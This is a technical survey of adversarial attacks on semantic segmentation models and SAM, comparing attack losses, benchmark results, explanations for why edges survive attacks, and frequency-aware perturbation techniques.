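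They also designed a loss for mIoU, which gives each class equal weight however few pixels it has. The IoU of a class divides its correctly labelled pixels by all the pixels that either belong to it or carry its label. The accuracy of the class has the same numerator, but counts only the pixels that belong to it:

$$\frac{h}{h + m + f} \;\le\; \frac{h}{h + m}$$

Suppose that, of the pixels that belong to a class, the model labels $h$ correctly and misses $m$, and that it wrongly adds $f$ pixels from other classes. The IoU for that class is $h/(h+m+f)$, which can't exceed its accuracy, $h/(h+m)$. An attack that lowers the average of the class accuracies therefore also lowers the upper bound on mIoU. Croce and colleagues divide each pixel's masked cross-entropy by the number of training pixels in its class, so a pixel from a rare class counts for more than one from a common class such as sky.

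The Segmentation Ensemble Attack (SEA) runs a 300-step attack with each of the masked, balanced and Jensen–Shannon losses and keeps the result that hurts the model most. To measure worst-case accuracy, it picks the most damaging perturbation for each image. The mIoU depends on all images together, so SEA starts from the single attack that lowers it most and tries swapping in perturbations from the other attacks, image by image, until the score stops falling.

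The table shows results on VOC for a UPerNet defended by adversarial training and an encoder that already resisted attacks as a classifier. Its mIoU without an attack is 75.9%.

| Budget | CosPGD | SegPGD | Balanced loss alone | SEA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 65.6 | 64.8 | 67.4 | 64.9 |
| 8/255 | 47.3 | 41.4 | 38.4 | 34.6 |
| 12/255 | 26.4 | 15.8 | 6.7 | 5.5 |

At 4/255, the budget used in training, the choice of attack makes almost no difference. At 12/255, the model appears to keep some robustness under SegPGD but has very little under SEA.

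Part of the advantage comes from the search method. SEA uses APGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, and takes 900 steps in total where the other attacks take 300. When Agnihotri and colleagues ran SegPGD inside SEA's code with APGD, it was about level with the balanced loss at 8/255, reaching 38.69%, but well behind at 12/255, reaching 11.27%. CosPGD's low ranking also depends on how its weight is computed. Croce and colleagues used a sigmoid, which converts each class score separately, whereas the published version uses a softmax, which converts each score relative to the others. If the correct class scores 5 and a wrong one scores 10, the sigmoid version gives the pixel a weight of 0.70 and the softmax version 0.007, so only the softmax version gives little weight to a pixel that is already misclassified. With the softmax, CosPGD reached 39.52% at 8/255, and its large lead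 over SegPGD on undefended models disappeared.

SEA's paper doesn't compare SEA with plain PGD, but results for an earlier defence, DDC-AT, allow a rough comparison. DDC-AT is an adversarially trained PSPNet with a clean mIoU of about 76% on VOC. At 8/255, Gu and colleagues found that its mIoU fell to 28.46% under ten steps of PGD and 10.51% under 100. Croce and colleagues reduced it to 0.0% with SEA, and to 0.1% with a budget of only 2/255. The complaint about standard attacks is therefore justified for defended models, because a weak attack can make a defence look much better than it is.

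### Evaluations from 2025 and 2026

Newer papers continue to adjust the weighting. *TsallisPGD* (2026) changes it during the attack on a fixed schedule and compares the result with plain PGD, SegPGD, CosPGD and the masked and Jensen–Shannon losses across 21 combinations of model, dataset and budget, with 300 steps each. The new attack had an average rank of 1.57 by mIoU, ahead of CosPGD at 2.57, and 1.38 by accuracy, ahead of the masked loss at 2.43. An average rank does not measure how large the differences are. No attack came first in every combination, so testing a defence with a single attack is still risky.

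*Erosion Attack for Adversarial Training to Enhance Semantic Segmentation Robustness* (2026) reports an mIoU below 3% on VOC after ten steps at 8/255, using PSPNet and DeepLabV3, and presents this as an improvement over PGD, SegPGD and CosPGD. However, Agnihotri and colleagues had already reported 0.41% and 0.69% for CosPGD on the same two architectures with the same budget and number of steps. Because the models come from separate training runs, these figures don't establish which attack is stronger.

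The ranking can also change when the attacker has no access to the target model. *FSPGD* (2025) computes perturbations on one segmentation network and tests them on another. With the same perturbation budget, step size and number of steps, its attack lowered mIoU more on average than RP-PGD, a recent attack designed for segmentation.

### Removing a mask from SAM

With SAM there is no correct class, so the loss has to work on the scores directly. Zhang and colleagues used a target score of −10 for mask removal. If $s_i$ is the score at pixel $i$, a loss with this target can take the form

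$$L = \sum_i \left(\max(s_i, -10) + 10\right)^2$$

which the attacker tries to reduce. A pixel with a score of 5 contributes a derivative of 30, a pixel at −8 contributes 4, and a pixel at or below −10 contributes nothing. The pixels furthest from the goal have the most influence, and finished ones drop out. This is the reverse of what happens with cross-entropy, and it needs no schedule or extra weights.

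This helps explain why ten steps of plain PGD were enough to remove almost the whole mask when the attack and the test used the same click. Zhang and colleagues also found that they could make SAM return any mask they wanted, which is a form of label flipping because the attacker chooses which pixels fall inside the mask. A better attack could improve only slightly on either goal in this setting.

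However, the same perturbation does much less damage when someone clicks elsewhere. Computing it against hundreds of clicks helps, but someone who publishes a protected photograph cannot control where another person will click, or whether they will draw a box instead.

*Practical Region-level Attack against Segment Anything Models* (2024) takes an intermediate approach, in which the attacker chooses a part of the image and tries to make SAM fail inside it. The attack worked on several versions of SAM, with and without access to the target model, though the study concentrates on clicks. In *Robust SAM*, Long, Xu and colleagues (2025) studied how attacks transfer from one type of prompt to another. They report that their attack succeeds more often than earlier ones on both SAM and SAM2, and that a defence which adapts only 512 parameters improves mIoU by at least 15% under various attacks.

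### Attacking the encoder

Because SAM's encoder runs before any prompt arrives, an attacker can leave prompts out of the loss altogether. *Segment (Almost) Nothing* (2023) belongs to this family of prompt-agnostic attacks. An encoder attack looks for the perturbation $\delta$ that moves the encoder's output $E$ as far as possible from its original value:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \; d\big(E(x+\delta),\, E(x)\big)$$

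where $d$ is a measure of distance. With squared distance, the gradient at $\delta = 0$ is exactly zero, because the two outputs are identical there and any change can only increase the distance. The attack therefore has to start from a random perturbation.

Moving a location's vector far from its original value does not guarantee a wrong mask. SAM's decoder finishes with a dot product between a prompt vector and a vector for each location, and a positive score puts the location in the mask. Suppose the prompt vector is (1, 0) and a location has the vector (3, 0), which gives a score of 3. Moving the location's vector to (3, 4) or to (−1, 0) shifts it by the same distance, 4, but the first move leaves the score at 3, while the second lowers it to −1 and takes the location out of the mask. The real decoder processes the vectors further before this step, but a distance loss still rewards both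 changes equally.

According to *SAM Encoder Breach by Adversarial Simplicial Complex Triggers Downstream Model Failures* (2025), encoder attacks are also not guaranteed to work on other models built on SAM, and earlier papers barely tested whether they do. The same paper describes attacks that need the exact prompt, or the region it falls in, as having limited practical use.

Perturbations computed on ordinary segmentation models seem to transfer only weakly to SAM. Agnihotri and colleagues computed perturbations on DeepLabV3 with 100 steps at 8/255, then ran SAM on the perturbed images. In one picture, SAM still found a cow under SegPGD but missed it under CosPGD. They show only three pictures, which they describe as random samples, and give no scores because SAM's masks have no class labels and are often finer than the annotations.

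Standard methods fail to produce a universal perturbation for SAM, so Han and colleagues changed the loss. Their method uses contrastive learning, which trains features of related inputs to be similar and features of unrelated inputs to differ. The perturbation is the reference, and an altered version of it is the related input. The loss therefore uses the perturbation's own features instead of one image's mask.

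### Flattening needs a different loss

A mask-removal loss can reach its minimum without flattening anything. In the formula above, scores of −10 and −20 both give a loss of zero, so an object at −20 against a background at −10 stays perfectly visible in the confidence map. Flattening requires a loss that penalises deviation in both directions, for example

$$L = \sum_i (s_i - c)^2$$

where $c$ is the chosen constant. PGD can minimise this loss as it can any other, and when contours remain after such an attack, the choice of goal no longer explains them.

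Croce and colleagues came close to making a semantic segmentation model give every pixel the same label. They chose a target class, such as "grass" or "sky", and used the Jensen–Shannon loss to push every pixel towards it. In their ADE20K example, a budget of 2/255 was enough to completely change an undefended model's label map. But a uniform label map can hide uneven scores. If "sky" beats every other class by 8 points inside a building and by only 1 point along its edges, the building's outline remains in the score margins even though every pixel is labelled "sky".

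## Why edges and textures survive an attack

The evidence for leftover contours is mostly visual. Song and colleagues show SAM's confidence maps after Attack-SAM, Zhang and colleagues' mask-removal attack. Outlines and patches of texture are still recognisable in the maps, but the caption doesn't include the perturbation budget or the prompt. Song and colleagues also write that edges survive their own flattening loss when they use it alone, but their results table has no row for that case. They don't measure how much contour remains, or on how many images.

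They blame the image's high frequencies but do not test this explanation. There are other candidates, and more than one may be right.

Edges and textures survive Attack-SAM partly because its clipped loss ignores differences between scores below −10. Zhang and colleagues also tried a plain squared-error loss, which pulls every score towards −10 from either side. After ten steps of PGD, the plain loss left an mIoU of 0.1639, compared with 0.0487 for the clipped loss. After a single step, the results were almost the same (0.4868 and 0.4807), since few scores get below −10 that quickly. The plain loss, which aims for a flat map, therefore removed masks less completely at the same budget, presumably because some of the perturbation went into raising scores that were already low enough. Zhang and colleagues did not report how flat either map was.

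The remaining explanations concern the picture, the average over pixels and the perturbation itself.

### How much contrast a perturbation can remove

Suppose a wall with a brightness of 200 meets a shadow with a brightness of 50. An attacker who can change each pixel by at most 16 grey levels can darken the wall to 184 and lighten the shadow to 66. This reduces the difference across the edge from 150 levels to 118, which is the smallest the attacker can make it.

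If the pixels in a piece of fabric alternate between 90 and 110, the attacker can turn it a uniform grey by adding 10 to the dark pixels and subtracting 10 from the light ones. The attacker can therefore erase this texture completely, even though it has the highest frequency that an image can hold.

What a perturbation can erase therefore depends on amplitude, and frequency alone doesn't determine that.

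It is less clear whether this arithmetic explains the confidence maps. If contrast alone determined what survives, faint textures should disappear first and strong edges last, but Song and colleagues report remnants of both textures and edges. Contrast could still explain some of the surviving textures, since coarse gravel that varies by 40 levels either way would keep at least 24 of them. PGD also need not smooth a texture. It follows the gradient of the loss, which may leave a faint texture in place or add a new one.

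### Hiding an edge without erasing it

Zhang and colleagues removed SAM's masks by changing each pixel by at most 8 grey levels, which is far too little to erase a strong outline. They could also make the mask cover the whole image, so that even pixels along the outlines scored above zero. An attack can therefore hide an edge that is still in the picture by changing the features the network computes from it.

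An experiment in *Shape Defense Against Adversarial Attacks* (2020) used HED, a neural network that draws the edges of an image, followed by a classifier that sees only the drawing. Five steps of PGD at 8/255 against the combined system reduced accuracy on 500 images from 0.793 to 0.003. The experiment then ran the same attacked images through the Canny edge detector, which uses a fixed formula based on changes in brightness, and a classifier trained on Canny drawings. This classifier's accuracy was 0.548, compared with 0.767 on clean images. The attack evidently left most of the useful edges in the images, although it did some damage to the Canny drawings.

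Cosgrove and Yuille (2019), in *Adversarial Examples for Edge Detection*, attacked the edge detector HED directly, and their results are the closest available evidence on which edges survive. They used ten steps of a PGD-like attack with momentum, which carries part of each step's direction over to the next. In a suppression attack, they tried to lower the edge probability at every pixel to zero. In an inverse-target attack, they tried to turn edges into non-edges and vice versa.

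The output was scored with the F-score, which combines the share of true edges found with the share of reported edges that are real, using the single threshold that works best across the dataset. If an attack merely made all edges fainter by the same factor, lowering the threshold by that factor would keep the score the same. This makes the F-score a better measure of legible contours than mIoU.

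| Budget (grey levels) | Suppression | Inverse target |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.775 | 0.775 |
| 4 | 0.702 | 0.445 |
| 8 | 0.645 | 0.332 |
| 16 | 0.573 | 0.312 |

Even with 16 grey levels, suppression left much of the contour map usable. In one example, the outline of a buffalo remained, though with a much lower probability. Cosgrove and Yuille write that the attacks "typically fail to suppress unambiguous edges", such as the animal's high-contrast leg, and succeed on edges that need more context, such as the line between a mountain and the sky. This fits the contrast explanation well, but they give only examples and don't sort the surviving edges by contrast. HED is also a convolutional network and much smaller than SAM.

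The inverse-target attack did far more damage with the same perturbation budget. It seems easier to hide real contours among false ones than to suppress them. Adding edges also did more damage than suppressing them when Cosgrove and Yuille ran DeepLabv3+, a semantic segmentation network, on images perturbed against HED. Its mIoU fell from 0.822 to 0.681 with edge suppression, and to 0.553 with an attack designed to create edges everywhere. When they shuffled the pixels of that second perturbation, the mIoU was 0.775, so the pattern of the noise mattered more than its amount.

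The suppression attack, which aimed to remove edges from HED's output, added fine detail to the input images instead of smoothing them. Cosgrove and Yuille measured the average strength of the Laplacian, which compares each pixel with its neighbours and is large where there is fine detail. It rose from 37.2 in the original images to 50.6 after suppression, the largest increase of the four attacks they compared.

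HED also outputs edge maps at five depths, and the shallowest was harder to attack than the other four. Cosgrove and Yuille suggest that deeper layers give the attacker more weights to exploit, and that each deep output depends on a larger part of the image. A shallow output depends on only a small window, so the attacker has less room to manipulate it where local contrast is strong. If something similar happens in SAM, the contours that survive an attack could come from features that still follow local contrast, but none of the studies discussed here shows this.

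### When a low average hides the contours

A falling loss can give the impression that an attack has almost succeeded. Suppose every score in the confidence map starts 10 away from the target constant, which is a squared error of 100. The attack brings 97% of the pixels to within 1 of the target and leaves the other 3%, which lie along the contours, where they were. The mean squared error is now

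$$0.03 \times 100 + 0.97 \times 1 = 3.97$$

The loss has fallen by 96%, and every contour is intact.

This explains why the loss value is misleading, but not why the attack would stop there. The derivative of a squared error is twice the error, so each contour pixel now contributes 20 to the gradient and each of the others only 2. The contour pixels account for about three quarters of both the remaining loss and the squared length of the gradient with respect to the scores. The other pixels outnumber them by 32 to 1 and could still outweigh them if they all pushed an image pixel in the same direction, but their small errors more likely have mixed signs and partly cancel. Further PGD steps should therefore mostly reduce the contours. If they don't, something else is keeping the contours in place.

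Cosgrove and Yuille also suspect an averaging effect, since edge pixels are rare and contribute less to the total loss. This could slow their attack because it uses cross-entropy. When an attack pushes edge probabilities to zero, the derivative of that loss with respect to a pixel's score equals the pixel's edge probability, so it can never exceed 1. If 3% of pixels have an edge probability of 0.9 and the other 97% have a probability of 0.05, the edges contribute 0.03 × 0.9 = 0.027 and the rest contribute 0.97 × 0.05 = 0.049. The pixels that already look like background therefore have more influence in total. Giving edge pixels a higher weight would test this, but Cosgrove and Yuille don't report trying it.

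### Which frequencies PGD-like attacks use

Contours could also survive if standard attacks put too little energy into the frequencies that make up an edge. Several studies have looked at the spectrum of adversarial perturbations.

The most thorough frequency analysis of attacks on semantic segmentation is by Kapoor, Bär and colleagues (2020), in *From a Fourier-Domain Perspective on Adversarial Examples to a Wiener Filter Defense*. They attacked all 2,975 Cityscapes training images and averaged the strength of each frequency across the perturbations. On ICNet, a fast network that processes the image at three resolutions, the average spectrum showed a regular grid of peaks. Individual attacked images had the same grid, but clean images did not.

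The grid hardly changed when the budget ranged from 5 to 20 grey levels or the number of steps from 10 to 50. It also appeared with four attacks with quite different goals. None of them is plain PGD, but one is an iterated sign-gradient attack with momentum. On a second network, FCN, the pattern was box-shaped. The network therefore seems to determine the pattern more than the image or the attack does.

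Kapoor and colleagues traced the grid to interpolation, the step that resizes an image or feature map. ICNet interpolates in six places. When they changed only the interpolation method, the grid pattern changed, and smoother methods weakened it.

A small example shows how resizing can leave a regular pattern. Suppose a network halves a row of four pixels by keeping the first of each pair, and the loss has a gradient of 3 with respect to the first kept value and 5 with respect to the second. The two dropped pixels have no influence, so the gradient for the whole row is

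3, 0, 5, 0

and a sign step changes only every second pixel. If the network averages each pair instead, the gradient is 1.5, 1.5, 2.5, 2.5, and the step moves all four pixels by the same amount. The first gradient puts a strong component at the highest frequency and the second doesn't. In ICNet the effect is less extreme, because the full-resolution branch also uses the pixels that the other branches skip.

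Kapoor and colleagues used the regularity for a defence. A Wiener filter multiplies each frequency of the incoming image by

$$G = \frac{|X|^2}{|X|^2 + |R|^2}$$

where $|X|^2$ is the energy of the clean image at that frequency and $|R|^2$ is the energy of the perturbation. If the image has 99 times as much energy as the perturbation, the filter keeps 99% of the amplitude. If they have equal energy, it keeps half. A defender doesn't know either quantity for a new image, so Kapoor and colleagues averaged the filter over training images, and in one version also over attacks. This only works because the perturbations have such similar spectra.

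The table shows the average mIoU gain on attacked images, in percentage points. The last row is non-local means, an ordinary denoising method that averages similar patches.

| Defence | ICNet | FCN |
|---|---|---|
| Filter averaged over all attacks | +6 | +3 |
| Filter from the momentum attack only | +8 | +3.36 |
| Non-local means | +5.8 | +0.61 |

The combined filter lowered scores on clean images by about 0.5 points. The gains are useful but modest, given that the two networks reach 67.25% and 48.48% without an attack. Surprisingly, the filter from a single attack did better than the combined one, even though the test covered all the attacks. Kapoor and colleagues take this as a sign that the filter generalises to attacks it hasn't seen. When the attacker adapted to the defence by approximating its gradient, the combined filter still did better than each of the other methods on its own,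 and combining it with non-local means did best.

The study explains where some of the frequencies in a perturbation come from, but it doesn't show that perturbations are weak at edges. A Fourier spectrum doesn't show where in the image the energy lies, and averaging over 2,975 images removes anything specific to one outline. Gradients shaped by the network's resizing steps may lack the frequencies needed to disguise an edge, but this is an inference. SAM also enlarges its feature map, so its perturbations may have their own pattern. Averaging their spectra would be nearly enough to test this.

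Cho, Ko and Kang (2026), in *SRAP*, found that 42.12% of the energy in plain PGD perturbations was high-frequency, though they measured this on ten face images. They attacked networks that encode a face's identity and appearance, to protect photographs against face-swapping software. They call the high-frequency share substantial because they want the perturbation to be less visible.

The percentage depends on how they divide the frequencies. They apply the cosine transform to blocks of 8×8 pixels and use the standard JPEG table to classify 41 of the 64 coefficients, or 64%, as high-frequency. Random noise with equal energy at every frequency would therefore have 64% of its energy in the high frequencies, and the PGD perturbations had a smaller share than that. Their share was still large compared with a photograph's. FGD2HF found about 99% of the energy of ordinary photographs in the low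 band of the Haar transform, although that transform divides the frequencies differently.

In *Robustification of Segmentation Models Against Adversarial Perturbations In Medical Imaging*, Park, Bayat and colleagues (2020) show the spectrum of a brain scan before and after an attack on a segmentation network. The attacked scan has more high-frequency energy. They built a detector on this difference, and it reached an average AUC of 98.09%, where 50% is guessing, compared with 91.48% for the same network working on pixels. But the score dropped to 53.15% when they left the lowest frequency in the corner of the spectrum instead of moving it to the centre. Moving it adds no information, so the comparison with pixels reflects how well the network processes a particular layout as well as how visible the attack is in the spectrum.

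Together, these measurements show that standard attacks already put plenty of energy into the high frequencies. This counts against the simplest version of the frequency explanation, which is that the attacks hardly change those frequencies. The energy could still be in the wrong places or have the wrong phase to disguise an outline, but none of the three studies tests that.

### Boundary pixels change label easily

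Other work on segmentation seems to contradict the idea that edges resist attacks. *Erosion Attack for Adversarial Training to Enhance Semantic Segmentation Robustness* reports that attacks affect pixels near object boundaries and in complex textures more easily than other pixels. Song and colleagues found features left after an attack in these same areas.

The erosion attack starts with correctly classified pixels whose confidence is below 0.8. The threshold rises to 0.91 after one step and 0.98 after three, so the attack spreads from uncertain pixels to stable ones. In a preliminary test, attacking only the pixels with a confidence of 1 had very little effect. However, cross-entropy gives almost no gradient at such pixels, so the test can't distinguish pixels that resist the attack from pixels that receive too little gradient to be changed. The paper also doesn't measure how far the selected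 pixels are from an edge.

Low confidence matters because it suggests a small margin, which is the gap between a pixel's most likely class and the runner-up. *Uncertainty-weighted Loss Functions for Improved Adversarial Attacks on Semantic Segmentation* (2023) uses a small margin as a sign that a small change to the input could switch the label, and gives such pixels more weight in the attack. In a linear model, the distance to the point where the label switches is proportional to the difference between the two class scores, but in a deep network this is only approximately true.

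The word "boundary" can be confusing in this literature because it has two meanings. A decision boundary separates inputs that get different labels, while an object boundary is the outline of an object in the image. *Dynamic Divide-and-Conquer Adversarial Training for Robust Semantic Segmentation* (2020), which introduced the DDC-AT defence, sorts pixels by a "boundary property". A pixel has this property if its prediction changes under attack, even if it is in the middle of a road.

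*Adaptive Hierarchical Certification for Segmentation using Randomized Smoothing* (2024) measured pixels near object boundaries, but with random noise rather than an attack. The standard method in that comparison segments many noisy copies of an image and accepts a pixel's label only if clearly more than 75% of the copies give it the same class. The table shows the share of pixels for which this method accepted no label.

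| Dataset | Near object boundaries | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes | 19.3% | 5.1% |
| ACDC (street scenes in bad weather or at night) | 35.0% | 20.2% |
| PASCAL-Context | 26.8% | 20.0% |
| COCO-Stuff | 26.4% | 20.5% |

Pixels near boundaries were less stable on all four datasets, by 14 to 15 percentage points on the two sets of street scenes and 6 to 7 points on the other two. Most still kept a stable label, from about two in three on ACDC to four in five on Cityscapes.

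*Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Segmentation* (Halmosi, Mohos and Jelasity, 2024) found that attacks often succeed on small objects even where large ones are robust. This may be because pixels near boundaries are easier to change, and small objects have a larger share of them. In a square 10 pixels wide, 36% of the pixels lie on the edge, compared with about 4% in a square 100 pixels wide. Small objects may also be vulnerable for other reasons, such as the model having seen fewer pixels of them in training.

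### Flipping a pixel does not flatten a contour

These findings are compatible with leftover contours because they concern a different goal. Consider a row of SAM's scores that runs from the inside of an object to the background:

12, 8, 2, −2, −8, −12

The mask ends between the third and fourth pixel. The third pixel has a score of only 2, so a small decrease removes it from the mask. Pixels next to the outline are usually easy to flip because the outline is where the score crosses zero.

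Now suppose an attack lowers every score by 14:

−2, −6, −12, −16, −22, −26

The mask is empty, but the differences between neighbouring scores are unchanged, so a picture of the confidence map looks the same apart from its overall brightness. To flatten the row at −10, the attack would have to change each of the six scores by a different amount (−22, −18, −12, −8, −2 and +2), so that pixels on both sides of the object's outline end up with the same score.

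In semantic segmentation, flipping the predicted labels of pixels near a boundary may only move the boundary. If a two-pixel-wide strip just inside a car's outline changes from "car" to "road", the car becomes slightly smaller but still has an outline. The attack has to spread much further to remove the shape, so the erosion attack keeps raising its threshold.

SAM's architecture may make flattening especially hard along an outline. The decoder turns each patch's vector into a block of 4×4 scores. In the middle of an object, those 16 scores are nearly equal, so an attack can lower them all together. Where an outline crosses the patch, the scores differ, so the attack has to change them by different amounts through the same vector. Contours could then survive even where the edge in the photograph is faint, whereas under the contrast explanation faint edges should disappear first. This is a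 guess based on the architecture. One could test it by running a flattening attack and measuring how the remaining differences between neighbouring scores vary with distance from an edge and with that edge's contrast.

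## How a perturbation is steered to chosen frequencies

In a standard attack, the network's gradient determines which frequencies the perturbation contains. A frequency-aware attack gives the attacker some control over these frequencies by changing one part of the procedure. The five common techniques differ in which part they change.

| Technique | Where frequency enters | Does the result stay in a chosen band? |
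|---|---|---|
| Masking the gradient | The gradient at each step | Not after a sign step |
| Optimising coefficients | The numbers that the attack adjusts | Yes, unless pixel values are clipped |
| Adding a loss on chosen bands | The loss | Approximately |
| Randomising the spectrum | The copies of the image used to compute gradients | No, the attacker chooses no band |
| Removing detail | The rounding of the image's own coefficients | No, the change depends on the image |

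The published methods described here attacked image classifiers. To use them against a segmentation model, an attacker has to replace the loss, and SAM needs its own losses.

### Masking the gradient

The simplest technique adds a filter to PGD. The attacker chooses a transform, such as the Fourier or cosine transform, and a mask with a 1 for each frequency to keep and a 0 for each one to remove. At every step, the attack transforms the gradient, multiplies it by the mask and transforms it back. PGD then updates the perturbation with the filtered gradient.

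Kouni, Perrakis and colleagues (2026), in *Frame the adversary*, give a general formula in which the mask acts on the image:

$$g^k = \nabla_\delta L\left(D^{-1}\,\mathrm{mask}\left(D(x+\delta^k)\right),\, y\right)$$

Here $D$ is the transform and $\delta^k$ is the perturbation after $k$ steps. With a cosine transform and a mask of ones and zeros, this gradient also lies in the chosen band, by the chain rule. However, the model now receives a filtered image. If the mask keeps only high frequencies, the image loses its smooth shading and the model may already misclassify it, so the gradient may work poorly for attacking the full image. Masking the gradient instead of the image avoids this problem.

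### How the removed frequencies return

Either way, PGD with a pixel limit then keeps only the sign of each value. Suppose the mask has removed the lowest frequency, the mean, from the gradient of a row of four pixels:

3, −1, −1, −1

The values add up to zero. After the sign step they are

1, −1, −1, −1

and their mean is −0.5. The step darkens the row as a whole, which is what the mask was supposed to prevent. A quarter of the step's energy is now at the frequency that the mask removed. One large positive value had balanced three small negative ones, and the sign step made them all the same size.

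The problem comes from the sign step, so it doesn't affect every version of PGD. If the budget limits the overall length of the perturbation (the square root of the sum of squares), the usual step divides the gradient by its length. The row becomes 0.87, −0.29, −0.29, −0.29, and its mean is still zero.

Clipping can also bring back frequencies that were removed. Suppose the limit is 8 grey levels and the perturbation so far is 6, −2, −2, −2. Adding 3, −1, −1, −1 gives 9, −3, −3, −3, and clipping the 9 to 8 changes the mean from 0 to −0.25. The limits of the brightness scale have the same effect. If the first pixel is already pure white, a step of 3, −1, −1, −1 becomes 0, −1, −1, −1.

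Many versions of PGD start from random noise, which on average has equal energy at every frequency. Steps that stay within a band can't cancel the noise outside it, so the attacker has to filter the starting noise too. Finding out which frequencies an attack used requires transforming the final perturbation to the frequency domain, because the mask alone doesn't determine them.

### Filtering the perturbation itself

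The attacker can instead filter the accumulated perturbation after each sign step. In the example, subtracting the mean from 1, −1, −1, −1 gives 1.5, −0.5, −0.5, −0.5. The mean is now zero, but the first pixel exceeds the limit of 1. Clipping it gives a mean of −0.125. If the attacker keeps alternating between the two corrections, the mean shrinks to a quarter of its size each time and the row approaches

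1, −1/3, −1/3, −1/3

which satisfies both limits. It is the original gradient, scaled to fit.

However, three of the four pixels now use only a third of their budget. If the loss is linear, the filtered step raises it by 3 + 1 = 4, while the sign step would have raised it by 6.

Limiting a perturbation to a frequency band only takes options away from the attacker. With the same model, image, loss and pixel budget, the best band-limited perturbation can't beat the best unrestricted one. When a frequency-aware attack does better than PGD, it must be for another reason, such as an easier search, better transfer or a different budget.

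### Optimising coefficients instead of pixels

An attack can also adjust the transform's coefficients, converting them to pixels only to run the model. If the attacker fixes the unwanted coefficients at zero, a sign step on the others leaves them at zero, but clipping the pixels to the valid brightness range can still make them nonzero.

Deng and Karam (2020), in *Frequency-Tuned Universal Adversarial Attacks*, used this technique to compute a universal perturbation from 10,000 training images, a classifier and a table with a separate limit for each of the 64 frequencies in an 8×8 block. Each limit is twice the smallest contrast that a person can notice, as estimated by a model. The limits range from 6.32 for one of the coarser patterns to 68.78 for the finest diagonal one.

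The attack builds up the pattern image by image, as Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues did, but computes each update as a change to frequency coefficients. It then clips each coefficient to its own limit. Setting a coefficient's limit to zero excludes its frequency.

With all frequencies allowed, the resulting pattern changed the label of 93.5% of validation images on VGG16, an older convolutional classifier, compared with 84.8% for the pixel-based pattern. On Inception-v3, another convolutional classifier, the figures were 82.7% and 55.1%. The pattern lowered the accuracy of a defended VGG16 from 66.3% to 51.1%, while the pixel-based pattern lowered it to 62.5%.

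Part of the gain may come from larger changes to the pixels. Deng and Karam limited the pixel-based pattern to 10 grey levels but set no direct pixel limit for their own, and they judged from example images that the two were about equally visible. In their pattern, a single coefficient at the highest limit changes some pixels by about 16.5 grey levels, and the changes from a block's 64 coefficients can add up.

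The table of limits also influenced which frequencies the attack used. In Deng and Karam's histograms, many low-frequency values ended up exactly at their limit, while most higher-frequency values stayed below theirs. The attack would probably have used more low-frequency energy if the limits had allowed it, so the final spectrum reflects human vision as well as the classifier's weaknesses.

### Adding a loss on chosen bands

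A softer technique leaves all frequencies available but makes some of them expensive. Luo, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Frequency-driven Imperceptible Adversarial Attack on Semantic Similarity*, minimised

$$L = L_{\text{attack}} + \lambda\,\|\phi(x) - \phi(x')\|_1$$

where $x'$ is the attacked image and $\phi$ rebuilds an image from its LL sub-band alone, using the Haar transform. The second term measures how much the blurred version of the picture has changed, and $\lambda$ sets how much that counts.

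The penalty is therefore zero when the two pixels in a Haar pair change by equal and opposite amounts, but positive when both get brighter. If a step adds low-frequency content, the penalty term in the next gradient counteracts it. A change of variables keeps every pixel within the brightness scale, so the attack doesn't need to clip pixels to that range.

The attack term works on features and doesn't need class labels. It makes the features of the attacked image less similar to those of the original, and more similar to those of the least similar image in the same batch. It is therefore more like the encoder attacks on SAM than like label flipping.

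Luo and colleagues ran the attack on an undefended classifier with and without the penalty, using images from ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs. The penalty reduced the low-frequency distortion from 1.05 to 0.06 but the success rate only from 98.56% to 98.01%, so the attack barely needed to change the LL band to fool this classifier.

In the example images, the penalty moved the perturbation towards edges and complex textures. The formula alone doesn't explain this, because a fine checkerboard has zero penalty in both clear sky and gravel. The attack term probably accounts for the placement. Perturbing edges would be useful against leftover contours, but a classifier's gradient may favour different places from a segmentation model's.

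The penalty gives no guarantee, and the attacker has to choose $\lambda$. The attack's success also depends heavily on the defence. On CIFAR-10, a set of small images, the attack lowered the accuracy of one adversarially trained classifier from 89.98% to 60.43%. The accuracy of a classifier trained with TRADES, a stronger defence, fell only from 84.92% to about 78.7%.

### Randomising the spectrum for transfer

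Long, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Frequency Domain Model Augmentation for Adversarial Attack*, used the frequency domain to make perturbations transfer between models. They measured how strongly each frequency affects the loss and found that the pattern differs between classifiers, so a perturbation that relies on one classifier's sensitive frequencies may fail on another. Their attack, spectrum simulation, randomly changes the image's spectrum to imitate a variety of models.

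At each step, it makes 20 altered copies of the current image. For each copy, it

1. adds random noise with a standard deviation of 16 grey levels,
2. applies the cosine transform to the whole image,
3. multiplies every coefficient by its own random number between 0.5 and 1.5,
4. transforms the result back and computes the gradient.

The attack averages the 20 gradients, takes an ordinary sign step and clips the perturbation to 16/255. It does this ten times.

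The random multiplication and the noise affect different parts of the spectrum. Multiplication can change a coefficient of 1,000 by up to 500 but a coefficient of 10 by only 5, so it mainly alters the strongest frequencies, which are mostly low. The noise is equally strong at every frequency, so it matters most where the image has little energy.

Spectrum simulation, using perturbations computed on Inception-v3, fooled five other classifiers 56.7% of the time on average, compared with 45.4% for a standard attack with momentum, but it needed 20 times as many gradients. A variance-based attack that also samples 20 nearby images per step is a fairer comparison. With momentum added to both, spectrum simulation averaged 83.9% and the variance-based attack 67.5%.

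Long and colleagues also applied the same random changes directly to the pixels, without the transform. With Inception-v3 as the source model, the attack's success rate was 15 percentage points lower than with the transform, which is good evidence that the transform itself helps. Transforming the whole image also worked better than transforming small blocks.

Nothing filters the final perturbation after the sign step, so it can contain any frequency. The technique is therefore useful when the target model is unknown, but an attacker can't use it to direct energy to a particular band or outline.

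### Removing detail

*AdvDrop* (Duan, Chen and colleagues, 2021) attacks a model by removing detail from the image. It applies the cosine transform to 8×8 blocks and rounds each coefficient to a multiple of a step size, as JPEG compression does. Rounding can remove a pattern or strengthen it. With a step size of 20, a coefficient of 7 becomes 0 and one of 37 becomes 40.

The attacker adjusts only the table of step sizes, one for each frequency. Every step size starts at 1, which leaves the image almost unchanged. The attack then follows the gradient of the loss with respect to the table, keeping the changes within a limit of 20, 60 or 100.

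Rounding is difficult to optimise through because its output is constant between jumps, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. Duan and colleagues replaced it with a smooth curve that gradually becomes as steep as true rounding. The attack succeeded on 97.2% of images with the smooth curve, compared with 5% with ordinary rounding.

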